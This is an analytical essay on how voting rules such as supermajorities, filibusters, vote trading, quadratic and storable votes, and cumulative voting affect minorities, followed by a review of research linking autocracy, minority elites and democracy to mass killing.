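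McGann concludes that high thresholds favour minorities that are large and united enough to block proposals over smaller or more scattered ones. In a community of 100, a group of ten can block a proposal by itself only if passing it takes at least 91 votes, and at that threshold any other ten people can block whatever the group wants.

A group may even use its veto to preserve an arrangement it dislikes. It may block a change it would otherwise welcome because it expects that change to lead to others it would hate. Laing and Slotznick found this behaviour in a laboratory experiment in 1987.

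### The worst outcome that can be locked in

McGann's main result is a proof that raising the voting threshold never improves the worst outcome a voter can be stuck with, and may make it worse. He counts a voter as stuck with an outcome if she cannot find enough people who would join her in replacing it with something they all prefer.

To prove this, suppose that the threshold is six votes, and that she and five others prefer some alternative to the status quo. If the threshold were five, she could lose one of those five and still have enough votes. So she can escape any outcome at a threshold of five that she could escape at six, but the reverse isn't true. Raising the threshold can add to the outcomes she might be stuck with but can't remove any, so the worst of them will be at least as bad as before.

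If moving the market takes five votes, a household can always find enough partners to move it, unless the market is already in the household's own hamlet. If it takes six, a household in the smallest hamlet can be stuck with a market in either of the other two.

McGann combined the theorem with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls thought they would choose the rules that made the worst position as good as possible. If so, McGann argued, they would choose majority rule, since a threshold of half or less could produce contradictory decisions.

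They also would not know what the status quo would be. McGann points out that a high threshold for changing a law preserves its wording but not its effects. A law giving employers the rights to their employees' ideas matters little when people stay with one firm for life, but a great deal when they change jobs often. Officials and judges can also reinterpret a law, and a legislature that needs a large majority to act will find it hard to correct them.

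The theorem is sound, but it shows less about minorities than McGann's conclusion suggests. It concerns the worst outcome that can last, not how likely that outcome is or what happens in the meantime. Five households may move the market away from the smallest hamlet every other week, and under the theorem the hamlet is still protected because it can always try to move the market back. That may be enough protection when the vote is about a market, but not when it is about an execution, which can't be undone. The Athenians reversed their order to kill the men of Mytilene in time, but no later vote could have helped the men of Melos once they were dead.

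A person choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance might care about likely outcomes as well as the worst one, and then her choice would again depend on the value of c.

The most serious difficulty is that the theorem doesn't help when one bloc always votes together. Suppose the 60 and the 40 disagree about everything. A member of the 40 will never find eleven partners among the 60, so she can't change a policy she dislikes, whether the threshold is 51, 67 or 100. The worst outcome is equally bad at all three thresholds, which is consistent with the theorem but gives her no reason to prefer majority rule. At 67, though, the 40 could at least stop the 60 from making things worse.

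### Coalitions that shift

McGann follows a fellow political scientist, Nicholas Miller, in expecting majorities to break up. A majority's preferences can go in a circle, as they did over the pasture. Voting theorists regarded such cycles as a defect. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, noticed that the patterns of opinion that produce them are largely the ones that other political scientists thought made democracies stable. He suggested that unstable decisions may help keep the political system stable. If no majority lasts, people who lose this year have a reason to keep taking part.

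Two minorities can sometimes protect each other without a veto by trading votes. Suppose a community has three groups of about equal size. One proposal would ban the second group's religious festival, and another the third group's. The first group supports both bans, and the second and third would each quite like to ban the other's festival. If every group votes its preference on each ban, both pass by two groups to one. But if the second and third groups each care most about keeping their own festival, they can agree to vote against both bans, and together they have a majority.

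Bargains with this structure, which Miller (1992) analyses in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, are not secure. The first group can offer the second a better deal, in which only the third group's festival is banned. The third group then has nothing left to lose, so it can help the first to ban the second's festival as well. The second and third groups now both wish they had kept their original agreement, and the cycle can start again. Each festival is in danger some of the time, but every group has some bargaining power.

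Miller also proved that where there is a cycle, nobody can be a permanent loser, his term for a person on the losing side of every possible choice between two options. A permanent loser's ranking of the options would be the exact reverse of the majority's. Her ranking is consistent, so the majority's would have to be consistent too, and there could be no cycle. The same paper describes a community divided into two blocs with opposite rankings. There are no cycles in that community, and everybody in the smaller bloc loses every time.

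Most communities fall somewhere in between. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that "the majority" is usually a different set of people on each issue. With five voters and three issues, every voter can be in the minority on at least one. It makes more sense to speak of a single majority where people's race, religion or class determines which side they are on.

Actual cycles seem to be rare. Grofman and Uhlaner note that observers almost never find them, and Feld and Grofman agree but allow that some may go undetected. This is a problem for the view that constant turnover protects minorities, but less of one if the threat of turnover is enough. A party that could leave a coalition for a better offer can expect its partners to treat it well, even if it never leaves.

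McGann's best evidence is that the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and other small European democracies pass ordinary laws by simple majority, have been governed by many different combinations of parties, and are not especially unstable. These countries also elect their parliaments by proportional representation and have strong habits of consultation, so it is hard to say how much majority rule contributed to these outcomes.

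### Hamilton and Madison on minority vetoes

Under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States before the Constitution, important decisions needed the agreement of nine of the thirteen states, and amendments needed all thirteen. Alexander Hamilton, Madison's main co-author on *The Federalist*, had seen these high thresholds in practice. He wrote in Federalist 22 (1787) that people feel safe when a decision needs many votes, because nothing improper is likely to be done, but "we forget how much good may be prevented".

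Hamilton's example was a war fought alongside an ally that wanted it to continue. If peace needed two thirds of the votes, the ally could keep the country fighting by bribing just over a third of the legislators. Because war would be the status quo, a veto would prolong it, even though a veto sounds cautious.

Madison took up the subject in Federalist 58 the following year, in reply to people who wanted to require more than a majority for some or all decisions in the House of Representatives. He granted that this might shield particular interests and obstruct hasty laws. But whenever justice required a new law, he wrote, "the power would be transferred to the minority". He expected a self-interested minority to use its veto to avoid its fair share of sacrifices, or to demand favours in an emergency.

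Both men objected to high thresholds for ordinary laws but accepted them for some other decisions. The constitution they were defending required two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and two thirds of both houses to override a president's veto. Neither foresaw that the Senate's rules on debate would create a high threshold for ordinary laws too.

### The filibuster and civil rights

American senators can prevent a vote on a bill by continuing to debate it, or nowadays by threatening to. Until 1917 the Senate had no rule for stopping them. After that, two thirds of the senators voting could end a debate, except from 1949 to 1959, when it took two thirds of the whole Senate. Since 1975 it has taken three fifths.

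In January 1922 the House of Representatives voted 231 to 119 for a bill that would have made lynching a federal crime and punished officials who failed to prevent it. Southern senators filibustered it that autumn, and in December the Republican majority gave up. The Tuskegee Institute, a black college in Alabama that kept records of lynchings, counted 57 victims that year, 51 of them black. The House passed another anti-lynching bill in 1937, by 277 to 120, but a filibuster of about six weeks defeated it early in 1938.

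| Date of vote to end debate | Subject of the bill | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1938 | Lynching | 37 | 51 | Failed |
| 16 February 1938 | Lynching | 42 | 46 | Failed |
| 9 February 1946 | Job discrimination | 48 | 36 | Failed |
| 31 July 1946 | Poll taxes | 39 | 33 | Failed |
| 12 July 1950 | Job discrimination | 55 | 33 | Failed |
| 10 June 1964 | Civil Rights Act | 71 | 29 | Succeeded |
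| 14 September 1966 | Housing discrimination and other civil rights | 54 | 42 | Failed |

The two votes of 1938 are weaker evidence against the filibuster than those of 1946, 1950 and 1966, because neither 1938 vote won even a simple majority. Some senators who said they supported the bill opposed ending debate on principle, so the figures do not show how many senators would have voted for the bill itself. In each of the later votes, a majority wanted to proceed and the minority stopped it.

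The filibuster did protect white Southerners, who were a minority in the country as a whole. But they used it to keep control of black Southerners, a smaller and much weaker minority, most of whom could not vote for the senators who claimed to speak for their states. In Waldron's terms, the decisional minority used its veto to block laws that the topical minority needed.

A defender of the filibuster might answer that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was stronger for having needed so many votes. The debate took 60 working days, and supporters had to win over most of the Republicans as well as the northern Democrats. After the Act passed by 73 to 27, Richard Russell of Georgia, who had led the filibuster, urged people to obey it. A law that passed narrowly in 1946 might have met more resistance. That is possible, but waiting for broader agreement left black workers facing eighteen more years of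 legal job discrimination in much of the country, and Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

Other democracies have managed without such a rule. Levitsky and Ziblatt report that Australia, Britain, Canada and France let a simple majority end a parliamentary debate, and that Finland abolished its version of the filibuster in 1992.

### Vetoes that did protect vulnerable people

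Some vetoes have protected people who badly needed protection. Between 1897 and 1917 Congress passed four bills to keep out adult immigrants who could not read, and presidents vetoed all four. In 1913 the Senate voted 72 to 18 to override President Taft, but the House fell five votes short of two thirds. In 1915 the House fell four votes short of overriding President Wilson. Roughly a quarter of adult immigrants in those years could not read, and many of them were poor Italians or Jews leaving the Russian Empire. They had no votes in Congress, but the status quo favoured them, and the two-thirds requirement preserved it for twenty years, until Congress overrode Wilson in 1917.

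High thresholds have also protected unpopular opinions. In 2006 a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress ban the burning of the American flag won 66 votes in the Senate, one fewer than it needed.

Requiring more than a simple majority would have helped gay couples in California, but it hurt them in Northern Ireland. A threshold of 55 per cent would have stopped the 2008 California vote that took away their right to marry. In Northern Ireland, the 1998 peace settlement let 30 of the Assembly's 108 members insist that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists, to stop either community from dominating the other. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party used this rule to block it.

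South Africa is perhaps the best test, because the same clause was attacked twice. The 1909 law that united the country let some black and mixed-race men in the Cape keep voting, and required a two-thirds vote of both houses of parliament, sitting together, to remove them on grounds of race. The clause failed to protect black voters in 1936, when parliament took them off the common roll by 169 votes to 11. Prejudice against them was so widely shared among white politicians that even a 90 per cent threshold would not have helped.

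The clause protected mixed-race voters, whom the government classified as Coloured, for a while. In 1951 the National Party used an ordinary majority to remove them from the voters' roll, but the country's highest court ruled the following year that this broke the clause, which required a two-thirds majority. The government then tried twice to get two thirds of parliament and failed. In 1955 it enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled the new seats with its supporters, which gave it the votes to remove Coloured voters from the roll in 1956.

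## Strong preferences and permanent losers

A majority can do great damage without wishing anyone harm. Suppose the 60 vote for a road that benefits each of them by one unit, but whose traffic harms each of the 40, who live beside it, by three units. The proposal passes by 60 votes to 40. Its supporters gain 60 units, its opponents lose 120, and the community is 60 units worse off.

Majority rule can also fail people when no single decision is harmful on balance. Suppose the same 60 people win all ten of the community's decisions in a year, and everybody has one unit at stake each time. Each decision pleases 60 people and disappoints 40, so the total benefit is as high as it can be, but the 40 get nothing from any of the ten votes. Weighing how strongly people feel would stop the road, but it wouldn't help these 40, because everybody feels equally strongly.

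### Dahl's problem of intensity

Robert Dahl called the difficulty with cases like the road the problem of intensity. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2022) summarises his view that a minority with intense preferences should be able to defeat a majority that hardly cares, but only when preferences really are divided this way. Dahl thought no constitutional rule could arrange this. According to adambrown.info's *dahl preface to democratic theory*, he rejected both judicial review and equal state representation in the Senate as solutions. Equal representation gives the people of a small state extra weight whether or not they care about the bill.

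The main obstacle is that nobody can observe intensity directly. If the community asked people how much the road mattered to them, the 40 could claim that it would harm them by 30 units each, and the 60 could reply that it was worth 100. Even honest answers might not be comparable, since nobody knows whether one person's unit equals another's.

Spartan citizens voted by shouting, which let them show how strongly they felt, while men shut in a nearby house judged which side was louder. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, point out that this gave an intense minority a chance against a half-hearted majority. But shouting takes little effort, and only the fear of looking foolish in front of the neighbours would have discouraged people from exaggerating their feelings. Modern proposals usually make voters give something up in exchange for more influence.

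### Trading votes

A voter can give up her say on one question in exchange for votes on another. Suppose eleven of the 60 live across a river and want a bridge. Each of them would gain five units from it and each of the other 89 people would lose two, so it would normally lose by 89 votes to 11. The 40 offer to vote for the bridge if the eleven will vote against the road. Each of the eleven gives up one unit and gets five, and each of the 40 loses two units instead of three. The road now fails and the bridge passes, both by 51 votes to 49.

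The bridge is worth 55 units but costs 178, so the community loses 123 units, about twice what it would have lost on the road. The 49 people outside the deal pay more than half the cost. If the bridge were cheap enough, the same trade would benefit the community, but the traders have no reason to care whether it does. Casella and Sanchez review research showing that trading can fail to reach an option that a majority prefers to every alternative, and can even produce a result that everybody likes less than another available one.

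Trading votes also requires having something to offer. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) describes a community where 55 citizens agree on every proposal and the other 45 always disagree with them. The 55 already win every vote, so they have no reason to trade for the votes of the 45.

### Buying votes

Posner and Weyl explain why an ordinary market in votes would fail, though money might seem a better way to reveal intensity, since people seldom pay for what they don't want. Such a market would put whoever cares most in charge, even when others stand to lose more in total. Suppose that one woman would gain $1,000 from a project, that votes cost a dollar each, and that every vote adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. A vote is then worth $10 to her. It is worth only 50 cents to a man who would lose $50, so he buys none. Thirty people in his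 position would lose $1,500 in total, but none of them would buy a vote, so she would outbid them all.

Quadratic voting changes the price. One vote costs one coin, two cost four and three cost nine, so the bill is the square of the number of votes, and everybody receives an equal share of the takings. If a vote is worth b coins to someone, buying v votes leaves her with a gain of

bv − v²

which is greatest when v = b/2. A person who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. The square is the only power that has this effect. If the price were the cube, someone who cared nine times as much would buy only three times as many votes.

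Suppose a vote on the road is worth two coins to each of the 60 and six coins to each of the 40. The 60 buy one vote each and the 40 buy three each, so the road fails by 120 votes to 60. The 40 spend nine coins each and the 60 spend one each, for a total of 420, and everyone gets 4.20 back. Each of the 40 ends up 4.80 coins poorer, and each of the 60 ends up 3.20 coins richer, which partly makes up for losing the vote. This gain also gives the 60 a reason to propose the road again next month, because they make money whenever the 40 have to buy votes to block it.

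### Wealth, collusion and malice

The calculation assumes that a coin matters equally to everyone. If a coin matters a tenth as much to a rich woman as to her neighbour, she will buy ten times as many votes when they care equally about the outcome. Posner and Weyl argue that quadratic voting would still be fairer than existing politics, where money already has influence. They had founded a company to sell the method, so readers may also want independent views on this point.

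Collusion is at least as serious. Ten votes cost one person 100 coins, but ten friends can cast one each for a total of ten coins, so anyone who can recruit friends or invent false identities can get the same votes for much less. A group can also gain by agreeing to buy more votes. Suppose ten people would each buy one vote if they considered only themselves. If they agree to count the benefit to all ten, each vote is worth ten times as much to the group, so each member buys ten. Their 100 votes would defeat 90 people who care just as much but buy one vote each. The agreement may break down, since every member would rather the others paid.

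The method also assumes that voters judge correctly how much an extra vote is worth. In a small group, an extremist may impose her wishes on the moderates because she knows that she is about to buy many votes, while they expect to win easily. Posner and Weyl report simulations in which groups of a few dozen almost always avoid such errors.

A worse problem is that quadratic voting counts a wish to hurt people in the same way as a fear of being hurt, so adding up intensities can't protect people from a majority that hates them enough. If expelling the 40 is worth three units to each of the 60, and each of the 40 would lose four, the expulsion passes by 180 votes to 160.

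### A fixed budget of votes

Giving everyone the same number of voting credits removes the advantage of wealth. Suppose each person has ten credits, casting n votes on a proposal still takes n² credits, and there are two proposals, the road and a new hall. The hall would benefit each of the 60 by three units and harm each of the 40 by one. Each of the 60 spends one credit for the road and nine for the hall, while each of the 40 spends nine against the road and one against the hall. The road fails by 120 votes to 60 and the hall passes by 180 to 40, so each group gets its way on the proposal it cares about more.

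But equal budgets show only which proposals matter most to a person, not whether she has more at stake than others. Suppose the 40 would lose three units on both proposals and the 60 would gain one on both. Everybody now spends five credits on each proposal and gets about 2.2 votes, so both pass by about 134 votes to 89. Equal budgets would therefore not help a group with a great deal to lose on every question.

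Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, are simpler. Each voter has a stock of votes to spread over several decisions, and each extra vote on the same question uses only one vote from the stock. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman tested the idea on students, mostly in committees of five in which three members always opposed the other two. Each committee made two decisions, one after the other. Just before voting on a decision, the students learned how much it was worth to them. They had to cast one vote on each decision and could add two bonus votes wherever they liked.

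The two minority members would have lost every time under majority rule. With storable votes, they won 22 to 26 per cent of decisions when the members of each side shared the same priorities, and about 15 per cent when priorities varied within each side. Shared priorities help because the minority's members agree on where to concentrate their votes. In those sessions, they earned 32 to 44 per cent as much from the decisions as the majority's members did.

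The benefit to the whole committee was less clear. Casella and colleagues measured how much each method achieved of the possible improvement over a coin toss. Storable votes scored two percentage points higher than majority voting when priorities were shared, but ten points lower when they varied.

A division of three to two, or 60 to 40, is right at the limit. According to the theory for this version of the game, when the members of each side share the same priorities, a majority more than one and a half times the size of the minority can win both decisions. So if one of the 40 changed sides, the remaining 39 could lose both. The minority also has to concentrate its votes. If everybody spreads their votes evenly, the result is the same as under majority rule, and one person voting differently usually can't change it.

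### A test on Californian voters

In 2016 Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions intended for that year's ballot. One would have made the police report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. The participants divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered to them. About half then received one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, choosing between four ordinary votes and a smaller number of heavier ones.

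Neither method changed any result, though the immigration proposal failed by only 124.6 weighted votes to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from the responses to estimate what might happen in similar electorates. The table gives averages from simulations that combined both groups and used three assumptions about how people cast their votes.

| | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
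|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of possible improvement over tossing a coin | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful results among simulations with a minority win | None | 14% | 13% |

A harmful result is one that left people worse off in total than majority voting would have. The differences in the middle row were not statistically significant, and majority voting was already doing well. Harmful results were more common when the simulated voters behaved as the participants had. They occurred in 28 per cent of the simulations with a minority win under storable votes and 36 per cent under quadratic voting. People may have been too keen to cast heavy votes. Forty per cent of those using quadratic voting put everything on one proposition, although only 24 per cent should have done so according to the theory.

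*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2018), another version of the study, added one ordinary vote per proposition to the quadratic scheme. Minority wins then occurred in 20.5 per cent of simulations instead of 31, and the share of those wins that were harmful fell from 32 to 19 per cent. The estimated total benefit barely changed, so it may be reasonable to give up some minority victories to avoid the worst ones.

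Other tests are also fairly encouraging. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated that a bonus vote would let a minority with particularly strong preferences win at least one contest 15 to 30 per cent of the time, and that 85 to 95 per cent of those outcomes would raise the total benefit. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey) found that laboratory participants did not follow the theoretically best strategies but still came close to the predicted benefit, because they spent more votes when they cared more.

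None of this completely solves Dahl's problem. The Californian results depend on people's own reports of their priorities, and nobody paid them to be accurate. Because everyone had 100 points, the survey also could not show whether one person had more at stake overall than another.

### The group that always loses

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano treats permanent minorities as a separate problem from majority tyranny. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well but rely on its own idea of what that means. Indigenous peoples outnumbered by settlers are an example. Christiano thinks people have an interest in correcting the biases of those who decide for them, and in living in a society that makes sense to them. People who lose every vote can do neither, so he concludes that democratic decisions have less authority over them.

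Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that majority rule does not give permanent minorities equal power. Suppose 60 people always outvote the other 40. Everyone has one vote, but a person's power also depends on how many others want the same things, and each of the 60 has 59 allies while each of the 40 has only 39. Swapping two people's ballots would not change the result, as May's theorem requires, but this does not help the 40 if they never trade places with members of the majority. Abizadeh concludes that federalism may make a country more democratic, because it can let a national minority govern a region where it is the majority.

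A common problem with federalism is that it can create new minorities within its districts. If 36 of the 40 people in the minority live in a district with nine of the 60 in the majority, those nine may become the district's permanent losers. A group that loses every vote does not always have a legitimate complaint, however. If 40 people propose every year to deport their foreign neighbours, they should lose every year. Christiano's and Abizadeh's arguments are most persuasive when the decision is about how the minority itself must live, such as which language its children are taught in.

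### Seats, turns and shares

Proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, is the most familiar remedy. The 40 would get four of ten seats, and might do well if the other six split and needed partners. But if the six always vote together, the four lose every time.

Lani Guinier, who also defended minority vetoes, recommended cumulative voting in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). Suppose 100 voters, divided into a bloc of 60 and a bloc of 40, are electing five councillors. If every voter casts one vote for each of five candidates, the 60 can fill all the seats. Under cumulative voting, each voter has five votes and may give them all to one candidate. The 40 have 200 votes and can give 100 to each of two candidates. The 60 have 300, so they can't get four candidates past 100, and the 40 win two seats. But the 40 have to be organised, because if they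 spread their votes evenly over three candidates, each gets about 67, and the 60 can elect four councillors with 75 votes apiece.

American courts have recommended cumulative voting in places where minorities could not win seats. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021) found in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* that, in a laboratory election where voting was costly, cumulative voting raised the minority's turnout relative to the majority's and increased the minority's share of seats. People are more willing to vote when they have a chance of winning something.

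Two councillors out of five can still lose every decision, so Guinier also wanted majorities to take turns with minorities. She described a children's magazine puzzle in which four children want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. Her four-year-old son said they would play both, first tag and then hide-and-seek.

A simple accounting rule can do the same for larger groups. Everyone receives one credit before each decision, and the side with more credits wins. The winners then give up 100 credits in total, and their balances may go below zero.

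| Decision | Credits of the 60 | Credits of the 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | The 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | The 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | The 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | The 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | The 60 |

After the fifth decision both sides are back at zero and the pattern starts again, so the 40 win two of every five decisions. Drawing one ballot at random each time would give them the same share on average, but with bad luck they could wait years for a win.

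Under the accounting rule, the 40 win the second and fourth decisions whether or not these matter to them. If the 60 control the order of business, they can make the colour of the town hall the second decision, or split a trivial question into several parts to use up the minority's turns. Storable votes are better in this respect because the minority chooses when to use them.

Taking turns doesn't prevent harmful decisions either. Posner and Weyl give the example of projects that bring two groups 100 each and cost a third group 300. If each group takes one turn as the victim, all three are treated equally, but each is 100 poorer after three projects.

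### When a determined few can rule the rest

If a minority can win some decisions, it can also win decisions it should lose. Suppose 10 people out of 100 want to ban alcohol and the other 90 oppose the ban. The decision rule determines what the ten need to get the ban passed.

| Rule | What the ten need to impose the ban |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 41 more votes |
| Vote trading | Favours that will win over 41 of the 90 |
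| Quadratic voting with money | To care more than nine times as much as the 90, or to care equally and collude perfectly |
| Storable votes with two bonus votes each | They can't win, since they have at most 30 votes and the 90 cast at least 90 |
| The accounting rule | To have the ban come up on their turn, one decision in ten |

The accounting rule requires the least of the ten. It is fairly safe when people can use a turn only for something like a festival or a school in the minority's language, and much less safe when they can use it to ban what others drink or believe. Communities that share out decisions therefore need limits on what any winner may do, just as Constant thought every government needed limits.

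Storable votes look safe in the table only because each voter has just two bonus votes. With nine each, the ten could cast 100 votes for the ban and win if the 90 saved their bonus votes for something else.

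## Mass killing under minority and majority rule

Mass killing is the most serious test of how badly a majority or a minority can treat people because, unlike a vote on alcohol, it can never be reversed. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, counted nearly 50 campaigns of mass murder between the end of the Second World War and 2001. By the estimates she collected, these campaigns killed between 12 and 22 million civilians, more people than died in all the wars of the period.

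Barbara Harff, a political scientist, counted a campaign as genocide or politicide if a government, or one side in a civil war, followed a sustained policy of destroying a group in whole or in part. In a genocide the killers choose their victims mainly by ethnicity or religion, and in a politicide mainly for their political opposition. She set no minimum number of deaths, and counted Iran's killing of about 900 Baha'is as genocide.

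To find out what makes such killing more likely, Harff studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, and compared the 35 that led to genocide or politicide with the 91 that did not. Medical researchers use the same design, called a case-control study, to compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Harff looked only at countries already in crisis because nearly all the killings happened during or just after one. Comparing Rwanda with Liberia, which had a civil war without a genocide, is more informative than comparing it with a peaceful country like Canada.

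Six conditions helped distinguish the two groups. One was an exclusionary ideology, a set of beliefs that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people.

| Risk factor | Odds ratio | Chance of mass killing if this is the only factor |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six | | 2.8% |
| Severe political upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 | 4.7% |
| An earlier genocide or politicide | 3.4 | 9.0% |
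| Rulers with an exclusionary ideology | 2.6 | 6.9% |
| Autocratic government | 3.5 | 9.0% |
| Rulers mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 6.9% |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 | 7.0% |

Having rulers from an ethnic minority raised the chance of mass killing from 2.8 per cent to about 7 per cent. Autocracy raised it to 9 per cent, and a country with all six risk factors had an estimated chance of 90 per cent. Ethnic diversity made no difference by itself. Harff concluded that it was dangerous only when a minority dominated the government, which fits the idea that a ruling minority needs more coercion to control a larger population.

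The result for minority elites was weak. If minority elites made no difference, a link at least this strong would still appear by chance about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for autocracy. When Harff replaced foreign trade with membership of international organisations as a variable, the odds ratio for minority elites fell to about 1.7, which could easily be due to chance, while the ratio for autocracy stayed at about 2.9.

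### Whether minority elites are more dangerous

Harff sorted countries into three kinds: those where the rulers' ethnicity was not a political issue, those where it was and the rulers represented the largest group or a majority coalition, and those where it was and the rulers represented a minority. Her result compares the third kind with the other two combined, so it doesn't show whether minority rulers are worse than majority rulers where the rulers' ethnicity is a political issue.

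Jamison and Richman, in *Recoding and Reassessing the Ethnicity of Elites*, separated the three kinds. They counted how many of the years in which a country was in political conflict included genocide or politicide.

| Rulers | Years of conflict | Years with mass killing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity not an issue | 647 | 108 | 16.7% |
| From the majority or largest group | 535 | 194 | 36.3% |
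| From a minority | 284 | 78 | 27.5% |

By this count, mass killing was more common under majority elites than under minority ones. Jamison and Richman suggest that minorities may be easier targets because they are outnumbered, and that minority rulers may hold back for fear of the majority's revenge. But the table counts a ten-year killing campaign ten times as heavily as Rwanda's hundred days. The table also leaves out Harff's other risk factors. Jamison and Richman did not rerun her full model, and they allow that her conclusion might be correct within it.

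Hazlett, in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that Harff's model compared countries at different stages of a crisis. For countries where mass killing occurred, Harff had used information from the year before the killing, which could be many years into a war. For the other countries, she had used information from around the start of the crisis. Some of the differences she found may therefore come from this difference in timing.

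Hazlett measured every country in the year before its crisis began. The link with minority elites became much weaker, and a result of that size would turn up by chance about 41 per cent of the time if there were no link. The link with autocracy became stronger, with its odds ratio rising from 3.4 to about 4.6. (Harff's table gives 3.5, which Hazlett corrected to 3.4.) When Hazlett dropped minority elites and earlier genocides from the model, it still predicted 27 of the 33 killings, as many as before.

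The rulers' ethnicity may still contribute to mass killing. Hazlett notes that many ethnically divided countries never have a genocide, so statistics may miss the effect of ethnic division even if it contributed to particular killings. Also, 25 of the killings in the data were politicides, some of which had little to do with ethnicity.

Harff's method also starts with countries already in crisis, so it can't test whether minority rule causes civil wars. Minority rule might be dangerous for that reason even if it doesn't make the wars more murderous. But in 2007 the political scientists James Fearon, Kimuli Kasara and David Laitin found at most a weak link between civil war and having a leader from an ethnic minority. So there is little good evidence that governments drawn from ethnic minorities are especially murderous, and much better evidence that autocracies are.

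### Autocracies and democracies

An autocracy is minority rule whatever the autocrat's ethnicity. The figures for autocracy are therefore better evidence about minority rule than the figures for minority elites, which reflect only the rulers' ethnic background.

Williams (2016), in *More Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, compared 139 crises using Harff's definition of mass killing. Mass killing occurred in 38 of the 107 crises in autocracies (36 per cent) and 2 of the 32 crises elsewhere (6 per cent). However, Williams mentions an earlier statistical study by Matthew Krain that found no link between autocracy and mass killing.

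The rulers' ethnicity was a political issue in 80 per cent of the crises with mass killing and 45 per cent of those without. Williams saw no theoretical reason for majority and minority rulers to differ and grouped them together, so the study can't show which are worse. It shows that risk factors are more dangerous in combination. Where an autocracy's rulers had an exclusionary ideology and their ethnicity was an issue, mass killing occurred in 19 of 23 cases. But Williams found this pattern by searching the same cases, so it may not predict future ones as well.

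Harff's data may understate the danger of autocracy. Her model used information from the previous year, so it classed Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972 as democracies, although the killing in both countries began after a ruler had ended democratic government. Harff found very few recent mass murders by actual democracies. One was in Sri Lanka, where government death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989 and 1990 while putting down a Marxist rebellion. The Sinhalese majority dominated the government, but most of the victims were young Sinhalese too, so this was not a case of an ethnic majority killing a minority.

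Democracies look worse over a longer period. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) lists 163 mass killings in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998 and scores each country's democracy from 0 to 10. Its definition of mass killing is broader than Harff's, covering the killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat. More democratic countries were more likely to carry out mass killings in the nineteenth century, often while conquering colonies, but less likely to do so in the twentieth.

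Partial democracy gave little protection against mass killing. After allowing for differences in income, Easterly and colleagues found clearly fewer mass killings only in countries that scored a perfect 10 for democracy throughout a decade. The estimated reduction was about two thirds. They caution that the data may exaggerate the share of killings by democracies, because a free press records massacres that a dictatorship might hide.

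The death tolls differ much more sharply than the number of killings. The most democratic quarter of the sample accounted for only 0.1 per cent of the deaths. This fits the political scientist R. J. Rummel's claim that "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely". But five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Germany accounted for 71 per cent of the deaths, so the totals depend heavily on those three countries. The calculations also leave out Cambodia and Rwanda because data on income or democracy were missing.

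Easterly and colleagues add that most victims of killings by democracies had no vote. Some lived in colonies, and others, such as Native Americans, lived within the country itself. In the historical record, democracies have therefore killed many people but very few of their own voters.

### Mann and the dark side of democracy

In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that democratic ideals are part of the cause of what he calls murderous ethnic cleansing, the removal of an ethnic group by mass killing. Democracy means rule by the people, but "the people" can mean the whole population or one ethnic nation. When politicians and voters merge the two meanings, anybody outside the nation seems to have no place in the state. Mann thinks this was rare in older societies because aristocrats despised their own peasants and did not see them as part of the same people.

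He estimates that ethnic conflict killed more than 70 million people in the twentieth century, far more than in earlier centuries. That increase alone is weak evidence about democracy, since populations also grew and weapons improved. His most direct evidence comes from European settler colonies, such as those in North America and Australia. He argues that the killing was worse where settlers had more control over colonial institutions than under more authoritarian colonial governments.

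Mann also claims that countries just starting to democratize are more dangerous than stable dictatorships. A secure dictator usually tries to balance powerful ethnic groups against one another, and that balance can collapse when he weakens. Mann considers established democracies the safest, but adds that most had already removed or forcibly assimilated many of their minorities.

Mann concedes that very few democracies have committed murderous cleansing, and that a government carrying it out is never democratic, because that would be a contradiction in terms. This makes the theory hard to test, since any democracy that turns murderous no longer counts as one. Mann answers that his claim concerns the earlier stages of a conflict, which he traces through case histories. He also accepts that there is no simple relationship between democracy and ethnic cleansing in the world today.

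The statistical studies partly support him. Harff reports that partial democracies, especially poor ones, are more likely than autocracies to fall into civil war or political collapse. But Hazlett found that once a crisis had begun, governments midway between democracy and autocracy were less likely than autocracies to commit mass killing, though more likely than democracies. Partial democracies may therefore have a higher risk of crisis than autocracies but a lower risk that the crisis becomes a genocide.

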